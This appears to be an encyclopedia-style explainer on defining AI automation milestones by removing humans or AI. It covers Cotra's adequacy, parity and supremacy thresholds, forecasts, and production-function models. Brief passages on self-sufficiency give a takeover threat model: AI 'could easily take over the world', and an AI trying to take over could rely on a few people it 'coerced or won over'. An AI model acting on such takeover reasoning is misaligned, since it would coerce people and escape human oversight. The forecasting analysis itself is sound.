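# Defining AI Automation Milestones by Removing the Humans or the AI

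## What it means to define a milestone by removal

A removal-based milestone marks a stage in the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by how much output would change if one group of workers, human or AI, disappeared. Forecasters mostly apply the idea to AI research itself. For example, a milestone could be defined by how much the leading AI company's technical progress would slow if it dismissed every researcher and engineer but kept its AI systems running. A slowdown of 100% would mean that the AI systems cannot make any progress on their own. If the slowdown were near zero, the company would no longer need people for this work, even if they were still busy doing it.

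Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, put the question in roughly this form in her predictions for 2026, where she counted AI research as fully automated if the slowdown would be under 25%. She developed the idea in *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026). Both posts appeared in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. The question is counterfactual, meaning it concerns a situation nobody has brought about. Doctors ask the same sort of question when they consider how a patient would have fared without a drug.

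### Farm machinery and the two losses

In economics, an activity's output is what it produces, and its inputs are whatever goes into producing it. On a farm, the output is the harvest, and the inputs include land, seed, machinery and people's work. If the tractors, weeders and tillers vanished, people would have to farm as medieval peasants did, and Cotra thinks yields would fall by well over 90%. If the people vanished instead, yields would fall by 100%, because nobody would be left to run the machines. Removing the people would also have cut yields by 100% in the year 1000, but removing the machinery would have cut them much less than it would today, because the machinery was far less advanced.

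The same two figures exist for AI. The AI-removal loss is the percentage by which output falls if the AI disappears and the humans stay. The human-removal loss is the percentage by which output falls if the humans disappear and the AI stays.

The losses from removing the people and from removing the AI can add up to more than 100%, because the same output can count in both. A driver and a tractor produce a tonne of wheat together, and the tonne is lost whichever of them leaves. On Cotra's farm, the two losses add up to more than 190%. If each group produced its own grain separately, they would add up to 100%, and an AI-removal loss of 90% would mean a loss of 10% from removing the people. Inputs are complements when, like the driver and the tractor, more of one makes the other more valuable.

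Substitutes are inputs that can do each other's work, and they lower the sum of the two losses instead. If a farm has a full crew and a fleet of self-driving machines, and either could bring in 90% of the harvest alone, then losing either one reduces the harvest by 10%, and the two losses add up to 20%. Real inputs are often partly complements and partly substitutes. A tractor is a complement to its driver and a substitute for the labourers who used to hoe the same field. An AI system that writes code can replace a programmer's typing while making the programmer's judgement about what to build more valuable.

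Evidence about the effect of removing the AI therefore doesn't show the effect of removing the humans, or vice versa. A company might truthfully report that its work would collapse without AI, but an outsider couldn't infer from this how well the AI would do without the company's staff. In early 2026, Cotra thought AI companies were in much the same position as the farm, because AI was clearly adding to their productivity but research would probably halt within weeks without any humans. She added that this was "not entirely obvious".

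### Uplift

Studies of AI at work usually report uplift, which is output with AI divided by output without it. Uplift determines the AI-removal loss, and vice versa. If AI doubles output, the uplift is 2, and removing the AI cuts output by 50%. If the uplift is 4, removing the AI cuts output by 75%. In general, an uplift of U corresponds to a loss of 1 − 1/U.

| Uplift | Output that remains without AI | AI-removal loss |
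|---|---|---|
| 1.1× | 91% | 9% |
| 1.5× | 67% | 33% |
| 2× | 50% | 50% |
| 4× | 25% | 75% |
| 10× | 10% | 90% |
| 20× | 5% | 95% |

The percentages can mislead because they start from different bases. Someone who says AI makes them 50% more productive is reporting an uplift of 1.5×, but would lose 33% of their output without it, since the loss is a share of the higher output. Large uplifts also correspond to similar losses. Going from 10× to 20× doubles output but raises the loss only from 90% to 95%. Cotra estimates that the uplift from farm machinery is somewhere above 10×. A loss of exactly 100% corresponds to no finite uplift, because it means nothing gets made without the machines.

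The conversion also assumes that both numbers refer to the same output. A programmer who writes code twice as fast has an uplift of 2 in coding, but the company's research may have sped up by much less.

### Other ways of stating a milestone

The best-known alternative is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition doesn't specify whether "most" refers to tasks, hours or wages. In January 2026, Cotra complained in the Planned Obsolescence post *Self-sufficient AI* that people interpret such wording very differently. The writer Dean Ball had claimed that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition. Cotra disagreed because the model still could not do some useful things that people do, such as run a vending machine at a profit. When OpenAI launched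 GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" but conceded that AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing". He also said that the term no longer triggers anything in a contract, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concludes that AGI has become a marketing term.

Sharper wording would help, but the definition would still compare AI with people one piece of work at a time. AI could win that comparison on 95% of the work while output without people was still zero, if nothing could go ahead without the other 5%. A removal test would detect this directly because it measures output without people.

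Cotra's own replacement for AGI is an extreme removal test: if every human died, could AI systems, with the robots and factories that sustain them, go on making more copies of themselves indefinitely? In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she debates the question with the journalist Timothy B. Lee. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI systems could do this within ten years, while Lee thinks it might never happen. They are at least disagreeing about the same event, which is hard to be sure of when people argue about AGI.

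Another approach is to score AI against experts on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking them. OpenAI's GDPval, built with the help of hundreds of experts, covers realistic tasks from a wide range of US jobs. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), an article by the research group Epoch AI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on GDPval shortly after the model's release. Yet AI's economic effects were still muted when the article was published in February 2026. Epoch AI attributes this gap to the need to score benchmarks quickly and regularly, which favours clean, closed tasks over the messy ones that fill a working day.

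An Epoch AI researcher tried to hand over three pieces of real work to AI. Claude Code built a working copy of an interactive economic model, but its predictions differed vastly from the original's. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article that, after some forty comments over two rounds, the researcher would still rather have rewritten from scratch. ChatGPT Atlas copied the text of a finished article from Google Docs to the publishing site Substack but made up the footnotes. Newer models may well manage all of this. The researcher also observed that when AI takes over one task, the bottleneck (the step that holds up the rest) moves somewhere else, whichever model is used. If AI could write better podcast questions than the staff, the staff would still have to think of good follow-ups during the recording.

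The choice of tasks also matters. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) built a benchmark around the fields where they expect the strongest AI to be worth most, such as chip design, cybersecurity and quantitative trading. The best model scored 12% in November 2026. Some evidence suggests that benchmark scores track what businesses do with AI. Newsroom America reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's economists had linked benchmark gains to faster growth in use, and had found that weekly requests to frontier models per active business user rose 3.5-fold between April and November. But requests are an input, and a business can make many more of them without producing much more.

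METR instead measures the length of task that an AI can complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. Its main figure is the 50% time horizon. When Cotra made her predictions, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest on record, at 4 hours 49 minutes. As Cotra explains, METR's statistical model predicted that Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the programming tasks that take around five hours for an expert with little prior knowledge of the project.

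The horizon varies widely with the kind of task. Epoch AI notes that it is 40 to 100 times shorter when the AI has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, which would turn five hours into three to eight minutes. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from spring 2026, estimates that it is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, which would turn five hours into a hundred. On tasks picked at random from an AI company's internal work, the same post estimates a horizon two or three times shorter than METR's figure.

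Task length also doesn't settle when people become dispensable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates how long the horizon (at an 80% success rate) must be before AI can fully automate coding. One of its forecasters cut that requirement from three years to one in early 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. The group still regards METR's trend as the best single piece of evidence on when coding will be automated, and that seems fair, but the trend doesn't show how long the horizon must be. Long projects also contain work that nobody could have set as a task at the start. Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* describes a software company that lost its largest customer midway through its growth. After months of discussion, the team decided that its real advantage lay in a minor detail of the original plan, and it spent years building on that.

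The share of code that AI writes is easier to count than any of these. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites company figures that put it at half of the new code at Google. But neither the human-removal loss nor the AI-removal loss can be worked out from this share. A tractor cuts practically every furrow on a modern farm, for example, and the human-removal loss there is still 100%. Engineers who lost their AI tools might write most of the missing code themselves a little later, or they might never get to it.

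Chan and colleagues also propose an experiment that comes much closer to removal, in which people alone, AI alone and mixed teams do the same research tasks. The human-removal loss for those tasks is how much worse AI alone does than the mixed teams, and the AI-removal loss is how much worse people alone do than the mixed teams. Chan and colleagues caution that the results would depend on the skill of the people and the choice of tasks, and that the experiment would have many of the same weaknesses as benchmarks.

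Defining a milestone by removal is better on some criteria and worse on others. *Toward Better AI Milestones* (Second Thoughts, 2023) proposed that a milestone should be clear and easy to evaluate, reflect real impact, directly address the question of interest and leave no room for flukes. It also argued that milestones based on real work tend to stop measuring progress once AI starts doing that work. For example, if the measure is the percentage of open requests on software projects that AI can resolve, AI will resolve the ones it can and leave open the ones it can't, so the score will stay near zero however good AI gets. A removal test largely avoids this problem because it counts all output, including whatever work people have moved on to. But it is hard to evaluate, because no AI company is likely to dismiss its researchers to run the test.

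### Why the wording matters more as forecasts shorten

Cotra argues that changing a milestone's definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years. (The median forecast is the number of years within which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to reach the milestone.) Suppose a strong version of a milestone comes three years after a weak one. A forecaster who expects the weak version in two years then expects the strong one in five, which is two and a half times as long. For a forecaster who expects the weak version in thirty years, the same three-year gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the forecast.

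Published forecasts partly support this. Redwood Research reported in spring 2026 that Cotra's median for the point at which AI matters more than people in AI research was early 2030, roughly four years away. Her median for the same point in the production of chips, power and everything else that AI runs on was mid-2032, roughly six years away. Redwood Research's own medians for two similar milestones were early 2031, about five years away, and late 2034, about eight and a half years away.

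Using a stricter milestone within AI research changed the forecast much less. Redwood Research gave a 30% chance that AI would matter more than people in AI research by the end of 2028, and perhaps a 26% chance that removing all the people would by then slow progress by only about 5%. The choice of sector may matter more than the exact slowdown percentage to a forecaster who expects AI to improve quickly once it does most of the research.

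When a forecast's date is near, someone will also soon have to judge whether it came true. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* first had to define that prediction more precisely, so that events could prove it right or wrong, and then gave it around a 6% chance under that definition.

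## Three thresholds: adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra had to tighten the definition of full automation in her own predictions for 2026, which she dates to 14 January in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). She counted AI research as fully automated if firing the leading company's technical staff would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She called the 25% "pretty arbitrary" and noted that a different number would make the milestone more or less extreme.

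On 3 April 2026, Cotra, in *Six milestones for AI automation*, proposed three thresholds that don't depend on a number somebody has to pick:

- A sector reaches adequacy when removing the humans would, for the first time, cost less than 100% of its output. The machines can just barely keep going by themselves.
- It reaches parity when removing the AI would, for the first time, cost more output than removing all the humans. People may still be better at many important subtasks.
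- It reaches supremacy when removing the humans would, for the first time, raise output. People then cost more to work with than they contribute.

She says no major sector has ever reached even adequacy. In April she thought that AI research hadn't either, but she could see how she might be wrong, because AI agents could already run for a long time, start other agents and leave them notes. Tens of thousands of them might advance the field a little over some years, even while writing a lot of terrible code. She also thought no company would hand its research over to AI at that point, so adequacy could pass unnoticed.

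### Why the thresholds come in this order

Let B be the output of people and AI together, H the output of the people alone, and A the output of the AI alone. The human-removal loss is 1 − A/B, and the AI-removal loss is 1 − H/B. The AI reaches adequacy when A > 0, parity when A > H, and supremacy when A > B.

Parity can't come before adequacy, because until AI can produce something alone, the human-removal loss is 100%, and the loss from removing the AI can't be larger. Supremacy normally implies parity, because the mixed workforce normally does at least as well as people alone, so if AI alone beats the mixed workforce, it also beats people alone.

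The exception is a workplace where the humans and the AI get in each other's way. Suppose a warehouse ships 100 parcels an hour with people alone, 90 with robots alone and 80 with both, because the robots have to stop when someone walks past. Removing the people would raise output to 90, so the warehouse meets the threshold for supremacy. But it isn't at parity, because removing the robots would raise output to 100, which a sensible manager would already have done.

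The two losses can also tie. If people in some sector could no longer produce anything without AI, the AI-removal loss would be 100%, and before adequacy the human-removal loss is also 100%. The tie would end, and the sector would reach both adequacy and parity, as soon as the AI could produce anything by itself. Parity would then be poor evidence of the AI's skill, because it compares A with H, and a sector can reach it either because the AI has improved or because the staff have forgotten how to work without AI.

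The 25% definition requires A to be more than three quarters of B. Cotra describes this as somewhat better than parity, which is right as long as the uplift is at least 1.33×, because people alone then produce no more than three quarters of B. But the two thresholds can be very far apart. If the uplift is 10×, people alone would produce a tenth of the joint output, and the AI would reach parity once it could produce slightly more than a tenth. Removing the humans at that point would still reduce output by almost 90%. A sector can therefore reach parity while depending heavily on people, even though "AI matters more than people" sounds as if it hardly needs them.

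### Chess as a model of supremacy

Cotra's example of supremacy is chess. She argues that if the aim is to win as many games as possible per dollar, computers alone would easily beat teams of people and computers. A team can still draw against a computer if the human defers to the machine on every move, but Cotra calls the human in such a team "pure deadweight".

Human help used to improve the results of chess programs. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Chess programs have become far stronger since. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may consult programs, almost every top-level game now ends in a draw. This suggests that people now add little, but a small contribution could go undetected because flawless play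 by both sides may lead to a draw anyway.

If a person adds nothing and costs nothing, removing them doesn't change the results, so the human-removal loss is zero. Cotra gets a negative loss because she counts the time and money the person takes up, which could go to more computer games. Whether a sector has reached supremacy may therefore depend on whether the money saved on people is spent on more AI.

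Chess also lacks most of what makes a sector hard to automate. Its rules are fixed, everything relevant is on the board, nobody disputes who won, and a program can do the whole job of choosing moves. A drug company has to decide which diseases to work on, run trials on patients and persuade a regulator. An AI that failed at any one of these could not bring out a drug alone. The chess example also removes only the players, not the people who build, power and repair the computers. If those people disappeared too, computer chess would eventually stop.

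### Six milestones in research and production

Cotra applies the three thresholds to AI research and AI production, the two sectors she expects to set the pace for all the others. AI production covers chips, the factories that make them (fabs), the makers of fab equipment, power plants and everything else that goes into building and running AI. The table gives the order and timing she expected in April 2026.

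| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Within a couple of years, possibly already passed | After supremacy in AI research |
| Parity | Another couple of years after adequacy | After adequacy, as AI and robots spread |
| Supremacy | Within a year of parity | After parity, as AI and robots spread further |

Cotra reasons that parity in AI research would in effect give the field millions of researchers instead of thousands. She thinks this would speed up progress enormously and bring supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mine ore and manufacture semiconductors, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Automating production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

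Supremacy in production would affect much more than the AI industry, because AI would have had to master many physical and scientific skills to reach it. Cotra expects that people would by then be worse than useless at any physical goal whose success an alien could judge, such as launching something into space or mining ore. Every country would rely on a fully automated military, and AI systems could easily take over the world if they tried.

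Millions of researchers may not be enough to reach supremacy within a year, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026) herself notes this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. But the November post also reports evidence that the milestones may come sooner than she expected in April. METR investigated Anthropic and found that the company's AI capabilities improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and it attributed most of the continuing acceleration to AI. Cotra writes that, taken naively, this points to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected.

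Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). The most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had previously put the chance of its arriving before 2029 at 50%. Their milestone is close to parity, and is reached when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. This is somewhat stricter than Cotra's version of parity, in which the AI only has to outdo the sector's actual staff.

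METR's finding is direct evidence about only one side of that comparison. Lifland and colleagues infer from it that AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which corresponds to an AI-removal loss of 41%. If that is right, Anthropic would be at parity only if its AI could maintain more than 59% of the current pace without any researchers. We can't tell from the speed-up alone whether it could.

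The same gap appears in forecasts about coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) define an "Automated Coder" as an AI for which the leading company would rather fire its software engineers than give up AI for coding. Their favourite method extrapolates the growth of coding uplift until it reaches the level they associate with such a system. Uplift compares B with H, whereas parity compares A with H, so they have to assume how large the uplift will be when AI alone overtakes people alone.

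### If every human were gone

Cotra's test for self-sufficient AI is whether the AI population could keep growing if people were removed from every sector at once. This is the most extreme removal, but slow growth would count. In that respect the test resembles adequacy for the whole economy that keeps AI running. Cotra places supremacy in AI production well past self-sufficiency.

According to *Self-sufficient AI*, the systems would have to maintain and eventually replace their chips, buildings and power supply just to keep running. They could make more copies for a while by compressing themselves into smaller models, but sooner or later they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and build power stations. Over longer periods they would need substitutes for whatever ran out and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

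Capability alone wouldn't be enough to pass the test. An AI that knew how to run a power plant would fail if the plant needed people to do physical work and the AI couldn't build robots in time. Cotra sees this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She expects companies to automate their own production as soon as they can, and thinks anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

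Cotra expects self-sufficient AI within ten years and thinks it might take only five. In their debate, Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of it arriving within twenty years at under 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 or 20% chance that it never arrives.

Lee's best argument is the example of robots that worked well but didn't become widespread. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose wheeled robots delivered lunches along the sidewalk at four miles an hour. They worked so well that he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that repairs, human upkeep and thin margins are to blame. A humanoid robot is much harder to make profitable, because it has to match the human hand's sense of touch and the body's ability to work for decades. If a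 motor in the elbow wears out every week, the robot isn't worth buying. Even with a good prototype, Lee estimates that it would take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable robots.

Cotra answers that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots. She suspects they are of little use mainly because their brains are bad, which better AI would fix. If production kept doubling, one could extrapolate it, as people do with solar panels. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* gives reasons for caution. Doubling from a few hundred robots is much easier than doubling from 500,000, and most buyers want today's humanoids for research or marketing because they can't do much useful work. Epoch AI still counts the trend as some evidence, since humanoids are scaling up faster than many products did at a similar stage. None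 of this contradicts Cotra's claim about brains, but the growth figures don't yet give her forecast much support.

Lee also doubts that companies will bother to automate the last part of each job. A robot bolted to the factory floor can do 95 to 99% of the work cheaply if somebody carries the parts to it, so he expects firms to keep that person and scale up the arrangement. If a mine in Chile needs someone for the remaining 1%, that person has to be in Chile. The number of people needed per chip could then fall steadily while the human-removal loss stayed at 100%.

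That possibility led the two to discuss a weaker milestone, in which people with cameras on their heads and instructions in their ears do whatever physical work the AI can't. Lee thinks such a society would be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but that it would include tens of millions of people rather than the thousands Cotra suggested. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI population also takes tens of millions of people. She would like somebody to map the supply chain and track that number, because once it fell to thousands or hundreds, an AI trying to take over could get by with a few people it had coerced or won over.

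Lee also argues from tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs and what goes wrong otherwise. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of this work by then, because automating it is profitable. Cotra also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest from textbooks and trial and error, though it would do the work badly at first.

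Lee isn't sure that replacing a fab's staff would pay. It would save their wages, but the fab might not run any faster, and he assumes that the routine tasks are mostly automated already. Cotra points out that AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, can make, so anything that helps build and staff new fabs is worth a lot. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but he suspects that the constraint is expertise that is hard to write down, so the most valuable work would be the last to be automated.

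If AI learns unfamiliar physical work quickly, Lee's points about tacit knowledge and the last 1% are much weaker, and the remaining delay is the time it takes to build robots. Cotra thinks AI might avoid even that delay, because superintelligent systems could direct laboratory research towards tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that smart enough AI would probably find some way, but thinks it could take decades.

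### Definitions based on human labour

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research rates AI systems by the employee speedup that would be equally useful to an AI company. A "3x AI" is as useful as making employees work three times faster at a company that has only the AI publicly available in January 2023. He assumes that staff have about six months to adapt and that the company can spend as much on computing for AI assistance as it does on salaries. The measure is close to an AI-removal loss, but it covers only labour. A 3x AI wouldn't triple the pace of research, because a shortage of computing power for experiments can also limit progress.

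A commenter found a problem with this wording. Companies use data and grades from other AI systems to help train reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Employees working at double speed without those systems might never have built a reasoning model, so by Greenblatt's definition the fairly ordinary model that supplied the grades may already have more than doubled research labour. Greenblatt replied that he meant only the kind of work employees would otherwise do, and conceded that this made the definition less precise.

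The commenter also described the opposite failure, in which an AI could be mediocre at employees' usual tasks but so good at mass-producing training environments that progress accelerated sharply, even though its official score stayed below 2x. To fix this, the commenter suggested counting either a doubling of ordinary labour or overall progress more than 1.5 times as fast.

Removal tests can fail in a similar way. If "removing the AI" includes removing the models that write training data and grade answers, work on current kinds of models might stop. The AI-removal loss would then be close to 100%, and AI research would reach parity almost as soon as it reached adequacy.

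Greenblatt's higher level is AI that beats top human experts at virtually every task they could do remotely, while working at least twice as fast and costing no more than five times as much. One objection was that engineers deep in the chip supply chain have detailed knowledge of their own plants, so an AI without that knowledge would fail the test even if it could learn the job in a month. Greenblatt agreed that he had underspecified the definition, and now excludes such narrow experience. Another objection was that employers would still hire people for tasks where the AI cost five times as much. Cotra's supremacy threshold avoids this problem because it takes the cost of human workers into account.

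Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) defines its milestone as AI systems that can substitute for any remote research and development worker at the leading AI companies. This definition is stricter than parity, which allows for subtasks that people do better. It excludes hands-on work, such as replacing hardware in a data centre.

"Any" is ambiguous here. An AI might be able to replace any one researcher while colleagues remained to catch its mistakes, yet fail if it had to replace all of them together. Forethought means replacing all of them, since it describes systems that automate every task in AI research. If a company could run enough copies of such a system, it should lose little or nothing by dismissing its remote researchers, and the system would also meet Cotra's 25% definition.

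## How to calculate the loss from removing humans or AI

No AI company has removed its human researchers to measure the effect, so for now any figure for the human-removal loss has to come from a model. Economists use production functions, which are formulas that calculate output from the quantities of the inputs. The result depends heavily on the formula, especially on what happens to output when one input falls to zero.

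### A formula with two kinds of work

A common choice is the production function with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = [aH^ρ + (1 − a)A^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. H and A are now the amounts of human and AI work used, not what each group could produce alone. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work replaces the other. If AI work becomes 1% cheaper relative to human work, a company that always picks the cheapest mix will raise its ratio of AI work to human work by σ%. The two kinds of work are useful only in fixed proportions when σ = 0, like bicycle frames and wheels, and become interchangeable as σ approaches infinity.

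Removing the humans means setting H to zero. If σ is above 1, then ρ is positive, so the human term in the brackets disappears and the AI term stays. Let s be the human term's share of the bracketed sum before the removal:

s = aH^ρ / [aH^ρ + (1 − a)A^ρ]

The sum shrinks to 1 − s of its former size. Output is that sum raised to the power 1/ρ, which equals σ/(σ − 1), so:

Human-removal loss = 1 − (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

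AI-removal loss = 1 − s^(σ/(σ − 1))

If σ is 1 or less, both losses are 100%. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so H^ρ grows without limit as H approaches zero. Raising the sum to a negative power then gives an output of zero. When σ is 1, the formula becomes H^a × A^(1−a), which is zero if either H or A is zero.

The table shows the losses when humans and AI each account for half of the sum. The last column gives the human share at which a sector would reach Cotra's threshold for full automation, a 25% loss.

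| σ | Loss from removing either group (s = 0.5) | Sum of the two losses | Human share at the 25% line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 100% | 200% | None |
| 2 | 75% | 150% | 13% |
| 4 | 60% | 121% | 19% |
| Infinite | 50% | 100% | 25% |

For any σ above 1, the sector reaches parity when the human share falls below half. The human share must then fall much further to reach the 25% line if σ is 2 than if it is 4, because at σ = 2 even a small amount of human work adds a lot.

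The two losses always sum to at least 100% in this formula. The formula has constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling both inputs doubles output, and people and AI working together always produce at least as much as they would in two separate workplaces. It therefore can't describe the farm where a full crew and a fleet of self-driving machines could each bring in 90% of the harvest alone, because it leaves out the size of the field, which limits that harvest.

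### What company accounts could reveal

An outsider might try to estimate s from a company's accounts. If each input is paid its marginal product (the extra output from one more unit of it), s is the humans' share of income. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) proves a more general version. If a company picks the cheapest mix of inputs and has constant returns to scale, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output would rise with 1% more of that input. If the company picks badly, its spending shares still reflect what it believes each input is worth.

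Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on what AI companies spend on running AI for their own research, though they cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. Any such figure would go out of date quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

Even a reliable spending share would not be enough to determine the loss from removing humans. If the human share were exactly a third, the loss could be anywhere from 33%, with σ infinite, to 100%, with σ at 1 or below. A spending share describes the effect of having slightly more or fewer people, but removal takes the number of people to zero, and no company's accounts cover that range.

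So σ matters at least as much as s, and the published estimates of it mostly concern pairs of inputs other than human and AI labour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a σ of 0.61 between the tasks that make up AI research, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The 0.61 comes from Epoch AI's economic model of automation, and models of this kind draw on estimates of how well machinery in general replaces labour. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ between research labour and the computing power for experiments. The two are strong substitutes in its baseline model, but σ falls to about zero in a version that allows for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced AI models. Removing the humans would leave the computing power for experiments in place, so this σ doesn't show how well AI workers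 could replace human ones.

Putting Tadepalli's 0.61 into the two-input formula would also give an absurd AI-removal loss of 100%, although people did AI research for decades before AI could help them. This happens because a single σ has to represent both how much the steps of a project depend on one another and whether one kind of worker can do the other's steps. A project may need both code and experiments in fixed amounts, even though the same person or AI could supply both. Models that divide work into tasks represent dependence between steps and substitution between workers separately.

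### A project with three steps

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours without AI: 50 hours of coding, 30 hours of experiments and 20 hours of choosing directions. The steps happen in sequence. AI is 10 times as fast as people at coding and 5 times as fast at experiments. It can choose equally good directions, but only v times as fast as people, where v is less than 1.

A sensible manager would give the AI the first two steps and people the third, so the project would take 5 + 6 + 20 = 31 hours. The uplift would be 3.2×, and the AI-removal loss would be 69%.

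If the people leave, the AI has to choose directions too, and the project takes 11 + 20/v hours. Output here is the number of projects finished per year, so the human-removal loss is 1 − 31/(11 + 20/v).

| AI's speed at choosing directions (v) | Hours per project without people | Human-removal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never finishes | 100% |
| 0.01 | 2,011 | 98% |
| 0.1 | 211 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 91 | 66% |
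| 0.5 | 51 | 39% |
| 0.66 | 41 | 25% |
| 1 | 31 | 0% |

The AI reaches adequacy as soon as v rises above zero. It reaches parity at a v of about 0.22, when it can finish the project in less than the 100 hours that people need alone. At that point, it is still more than four times slower than people at choosing directions. It reaches the 25% line at a v of about 0.66.

The uplift is 3.2× in every row because v affects only how well the AI does a step that nobody assigns to it. Even perfect yearly measurements of uplift would therefore show no change while the human-removal loss fell from 100% to zero.

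Uplift can also rise without people becoming easier to replace. If AI made coding instantaneous, the project would take 26 hours and the uplift would be 3.8×. At v = 0.1, the human-removal loss would rise slightly, from 85% to 87%, because the slow step would take up an even larger share of the AI's time when it works alone.

The flat uplift depends on several assumptions, some of which are unlikely to hold for long. The example assumes that the AI doesn't help people choose directions until it can do the whole step faster than they can. But an AI half as fast as people (v = 0.5) would probably contribute some ideas. If the two could share the step and add their speeds, it would take 13 hours instead of 20, and the uplift would be 4.1×. The example also holds the AI's speed at coding and experiments constant, though a system that got better at choosing directions would probably get better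 at those too. Finally, it assumes that people could still do the whole project in 100 hours if they lost the AI.

The result also depends on the team working on one project at a time. If people chose the direction of the next project while the AI was busy with the current one, the team could finish a project every 20 hours, an uplift of 5×. Real uplift would therefore probably rise gradually as AI approached parity. But faster coding or better scheduling would also raise it, so the rise wouldn't be enough to determine v.

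### When removing people would raise output

The loss in the table never falls below zero. If v rose above 1, the manager would give the AI the third step too, leaving the people with nothing to do, so removing them would make no difference. The same is true of any workplace where the manager is free to assign the work, because the manager can always assign none of it to people. The best arrangement with people is therefore at least as good as AI alone, provided that idle people cost nothing and don't get in the way.

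Supremacy therefore requires this argument to fail. It can fail because people must be paid, as in Cotra's chess example, because working with them takes extra time, or because a rule requires the company to involve them.

Suppose that handing work over between people and AI takes 4 hours per project, for briefings and reading each other's results. The mixed team now needs 35 hours. The AI alone needs no hand-over, and it takes less than 35 hours once v is above about 0.83. Above that value, removing the people would raise output, even though they are still faster than the AI at choosing directions. At v = 1, output would rise by 13%.

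If the manager noticed this, the company would stop giving people work, and the human-removal loss would settle at zero. It would stay negative only if the company kept involving or paying them, perhaps because a regulator required a human signature.

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) proves that hand-overs can have this effect even on a single step. In its model, a product requires a fixed sequence of steps. A worker can do a step by hand, or have an AI do it, check the result and try again if it is wrong. The worker can also let the AI do several steps in a row (a chain) and check only the last result. A longer chain fails more often, but it still needs only one check per attempt.

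In one example, a task has three steps. The first takes a worker 25 units of time, and the AI almost always gets it right. The second takes 6 units by hand and almost 12 with AI, because the AI succeeds only 30% of the time. The third is easy for the AI. If each step is done by whichever method takes less of the worker's time, the task takes 35.4 units of that time in total. If the AI does all three steps and only the final result is checked, the task takes 15.6 units, including retries. Giving the AI the second step saves time even though people do that step better, because stopping for a person midway would take more of the worker's time than the AI's failures do.

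The order of the steps also matters. In another example, the AI is fairly good at two of four steps and bad at the other two. If the steps it does well alternate with the ones it does badly, using AI isn't worthwhile for any of them, so the AI-removal loss is zero. If the two steps it does well are next to each other, the same AI does both and the AI-removal loss is 13%. Demirer and colleagues also looked at which steps of real jobs people give to Anthropic's models, and found that a step is more likely to go to AI when its neighbours do. This fits their model, though part of the evidence relies on a language model's estimate of the order in which people do their tasks.

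In this model, a person always checks the end of the chain, so the human-removal loss would be 100% no matter how long the chains became, unless an AI could also do the checking.

### Jones's model of research with bottlenecks

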